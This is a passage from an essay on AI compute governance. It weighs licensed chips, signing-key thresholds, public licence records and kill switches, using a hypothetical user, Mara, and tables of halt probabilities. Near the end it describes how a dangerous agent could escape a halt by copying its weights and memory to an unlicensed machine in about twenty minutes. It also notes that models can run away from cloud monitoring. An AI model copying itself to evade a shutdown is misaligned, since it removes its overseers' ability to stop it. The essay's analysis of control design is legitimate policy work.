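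Dalrymple suggests limiting the number of advanced agents with tradeable permits, which he compares to taxi medallions. There might be 50,000 permits for the whole world. Owners could buy permits from each other, so no official could refuse them one, but a richer buyer could outbid Mara.

Location checks can also hide which chip is sending the request. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that contacts a landmark server anonymously and times the reply to work out its own distance. It could then certify only that it is in a permitted area. The server's operator could not cut off Mara's chip, because it would not know which requests were hers. The operator could get around this by ignoring all anonymous requests, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips use landmarks run by several rival states. Dalrymple prefers satellites that constantly broadcast signed signals, which a chip could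 receive without sending anything. With either method, inspectors could no longer track a particular missing chip.

### Sharing the key

*Resourced Authority* says that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives could hold it. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue licences, mainly so that a thief who steals one party's key cannot issue them. Sharing a key also changes how often chips halt, and the effect depends on how many signatures a chip needs.

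Suppose there are five signatories, and each withholds its signature from a harmless chip with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If the chip needs only one signature, it halts when all five withhold, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If it needs all five, it halts unless everyone signs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it needs three, it halts when at least three withhold:

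10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Suppose each signatory has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous chip and refusing. The last column of the table shows the most Mara would give up to avoid one signatory's refusal, if she were sure that signatory would otherwise refuse for a month and expected the others to withhold 10% of the time. A month without her agent costs her $3,000 if she has only a mediocre substitute.

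| Signatures needed | Refusals that halt the chip | Harmless chip halts | Dangerous chip halts | Most one signatory could extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 1 | 10% | 90% | $3,000 |
| Any one of five | 5 | 0.001% | 59% | $0.30 |
| Any three of five | 3 | 0.9% | 99.1% | $146 |
| All five | 1 | 41% | 99.999% | $1,968 |

Requiring all five signatures gives each signatory a veto, so each can make its own demand, and meeting one demand does not satisfy the others. Requiring a signature from any one of the five weakens the veto so much that a dangerous chip keeps running 41% of the time. The middle arrangement does better than a single holder in every column, as long as the signatories decide independently.

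Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, but that every approving state should have to sign a new rule. In both cases, the states would need a consensus to restrict anyone. The drawbacks are that the most risk-tolerant state decides how strict the rules are, and that adding states makes agreement slower.

Expiry dates complicate a requirement for unanimity. If the current rules expire after three months and every state must sign new ones, any one state can let all the chips lock by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that fewer signatures should be enough to extend the old rules. If one signature were enough, a state could secretly extend the old, looser rules for its own data centres while everyone else moved to stricter ones. If a majority were needed, two out of three states could refuse to sign an extension for the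 third unless it met their demands.

The number of signatures required also determines how much damage a lost or stolen key can do. If chips need all five signatures, losing one key without a backup would disable them permanently. If any one signature is enough, a thief with one key could license every chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from such a theft, but smaller batches would also make it easier to refuse particular owners.

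### Signatories who act together

Suppose three of the five signatories are allies who always make the same decision, and they withhold their signatures 10% of the time. A chip that needs three signatures halts whenever the allies withhold, so it halts 10% of the time instead of 0.9%. The other two signatories make no difference, and the allies can extract $3,000 from Mara, just as a single holder could. A chip that needs any one signature halts 0.1% of the time, a hundred times as often as before. A chip that needs all five halts 27% of the time, which is less often than before because there are fewer independent vetoes.

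Signatories can also act together without agreeing to, for instance when they depend on the same powerful government or rely on the same mistaken intelligence. If all five always make the same decision, every arrangement in the table works as if there were a single holder.

Choosing rivals as signatories would make collusion less likely, but rivals may refuse to sign more often, out of hostility or to win concessions. If each signatory refused 20% of the time, a chip that needs three of five signatures would halt 5.8% of the time. Under Buterin's scheme, which has the same weakness, the world's industrial AI chips would stop in 27% of weeks if each of the three bodies refused 10% of the time. The bodies would presumably refuse much less often, because each refusal would also stop their own countries' chips.

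### Open rules and public records

Dalrymple accepts that a governing authority should be able to stop certain computations even if the chip's owner objects. He wants the owner to be sure of several things in return:

- The hardware will never help anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever updates come later.
- It will restrict computing only under rules that the authority has openly declared, with no secret lever for shutting someone down.
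- Its security functions, including location checks, will work on a chip that can receive data but not send any.
- Updates can permanently rule out certain future restrictions.

He also wants the signatories to be able to change who the signatories are, so that a system started by one country could become international without new hardware.

If the rules were public, the authority could not blame a refusal on a backlog. If a rule stopped Mara's agent, she could find it, show it to a journalist and challenge it in court. But a published rule can still be unfair, and with updates every ten minutes it could take effect before she had read it. Publication also reduces safety somewhat, because it shows a dangerous developer exactly what to avoid. Dalrymple would therefore keep some details confidential, such as the data used in security tests. Permanent limits on future rules would bind the authorities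 even if a ruled-out restriction later became necessary, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include such limits.

A public record of licences could also help to expose favouritism. A licence is itself proof that an authority issued it, but proving that none was issued is harder. Petrie and colleagues want proof that no licence was issued mainly so that states can reassure one another. For example, a state that says it has lost some chips could show that it has issued no licences for them, so they should not be running in a secret data centre.

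Keeping the signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature could make such a record reliable. Aarne and Petrie suggest this to stop states from secretly approving two conflicting rule updates. If licences were signed this way, a missing number would be evidence of a hidden signature.

A record showing that Mara's licence was late the week she complained, while thousands of other people received theirs on time, would be useful evidence for her. But a record that identified her chip would also let others see how often she renewed, and so how much she relied on her agent. A record also can't capture a threat that worked. If an official told her that her licence was under review and she withdrew her complaint that evening, the record would show only an ordinary renewal.

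### Commitments that owners make themselves

Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which a chip's owner chooses a rule for a fixed period, cannot remove it during that time, and can prove to others that it is in force. Two rival companies could each promise not to train a model above a certain size for a year if the other did the same. Each could renew well before the year ended, so a failure to renew would warn the other. To build trust, they could take turns committing a few chips at a time.

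Under this arrangement, a company that had made such a promise could not break it, but nobody could shut a company down for refusing to make one. A reckless developer could stay out, and the others would need another way to deal with it, such as sanctions or an inspection. People could also be pressured into a voluntary commitment. If Mara's insurer would deal only with agents whose owners had accepted its rules, her choice would not be very free.

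Chips that only verify claims go further by enforcing nothing. Aarne and Petrie argue that these would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power, because users would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. Such chips would also avoid the danger that one state finds a way around enforced rules, refuses to sign any changes, and ends up as the only state the rules do not bind.

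Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. Designers could build one by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. The authority could then never impose stricter rules on Mara, but it also couldn't make a dangerous owner install a repair.

### What users can do for themselves

A user can reduce the holder's power without anyone's permission by making a halt less disruptive. A spare machine or a second provider would help Mara only if its chips could run without a licence from the same authority.

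Mara would also need to be able to move her agent. If she keeps copies of the model's weights, her instructions and the agent's memory, she can restart essentially the same agent on another suitable chip, provided the software that runs it is available there. A model with 30 billion weights, about the size of Muse Glimmer, takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection takes 20 minutes. The memory is probably much smaller but changes every day, so with weekly backups she could lose up to a week of records.

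If Mara rents a proprietary model, she may be able to take her instructions and memory with her, but not the weights. Published models are easier to move. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of them on consumer hardware, away from the cloud and its monitoring. Controlled deployment would make moving them harder, because a model copy locked to her approved chip would be useless on any other.

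However, a dangerous agent could escape the same way. If it can copy its own weights and memory to an unlicensed machine, halting the first chip does not stop it. Mara could reduce this risk by keeping the backup offline or protecting it with a password the agent doesn't have, so that only she could restart it.

### Whether a harmless switch would be any use

One objection to these limits as a whole is that a switch too weak to harm Mara would also be useless against a dangerous system. A dangerous agent that fits on one machine could run under the baseline ruleset. A long licence would let it run for weeks, and its owner might need only one friendly signatory to keep it running.

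Aarne and Petrie's best answer is to treat chips differently according to their use. States could keep a veto over chips that train new models, while chips that run finished models would fall back to a baseline. The veto would then cover the most powerful new systems but not Mara's agent. This works well if the main danger comes from training more capable models, but badly if it comes from an agent already in use, because the baseline might keep that agent running too.

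Buterin's answer is similar. He thinks having 10 to 100 times more computing power could decide whether people can stop a runaway AI, so governments would gain a great deal by slowing the largest machines even if they did not restrict laptops. He admits this is only temporary, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

Longer licences may also reduce safety less than they appear to. An agent that can copy itself in 20 minutes could escape long before even a daily licence ran out. Stopping it would require a switch that acts at once, such as the encrypted trigger in Forzani's thesis, which a data-centre operator could use on its own machines. Outside licences are better suited to slower dangers, such as a company that keeps training a model after governments have banned it. In such cases, replacing daily licences with monthly ones could delay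 a shutdown by a few weeks, which could still matter if the training was nearly finished.

A stronger switch could also push people toward chips it can't control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves AI use to places with less oversight. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Owners who fear arbitrary refusals have another reason to seek unlicensed chips. This argument is strongest for ordinary users, since someone planning an attack would want an unlicensed chip anyway.

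Limits that stop an authority from singling people out seem to reduce the switch's usefulness the least. Responding to large-scale dangers means halting many chips at once, which general rules and Buterin's signatures would still allow. Under these limits, the authority could not stop only one person who uses an agent to defraud pensioners, but a court could still send the police to seize that person's computer.
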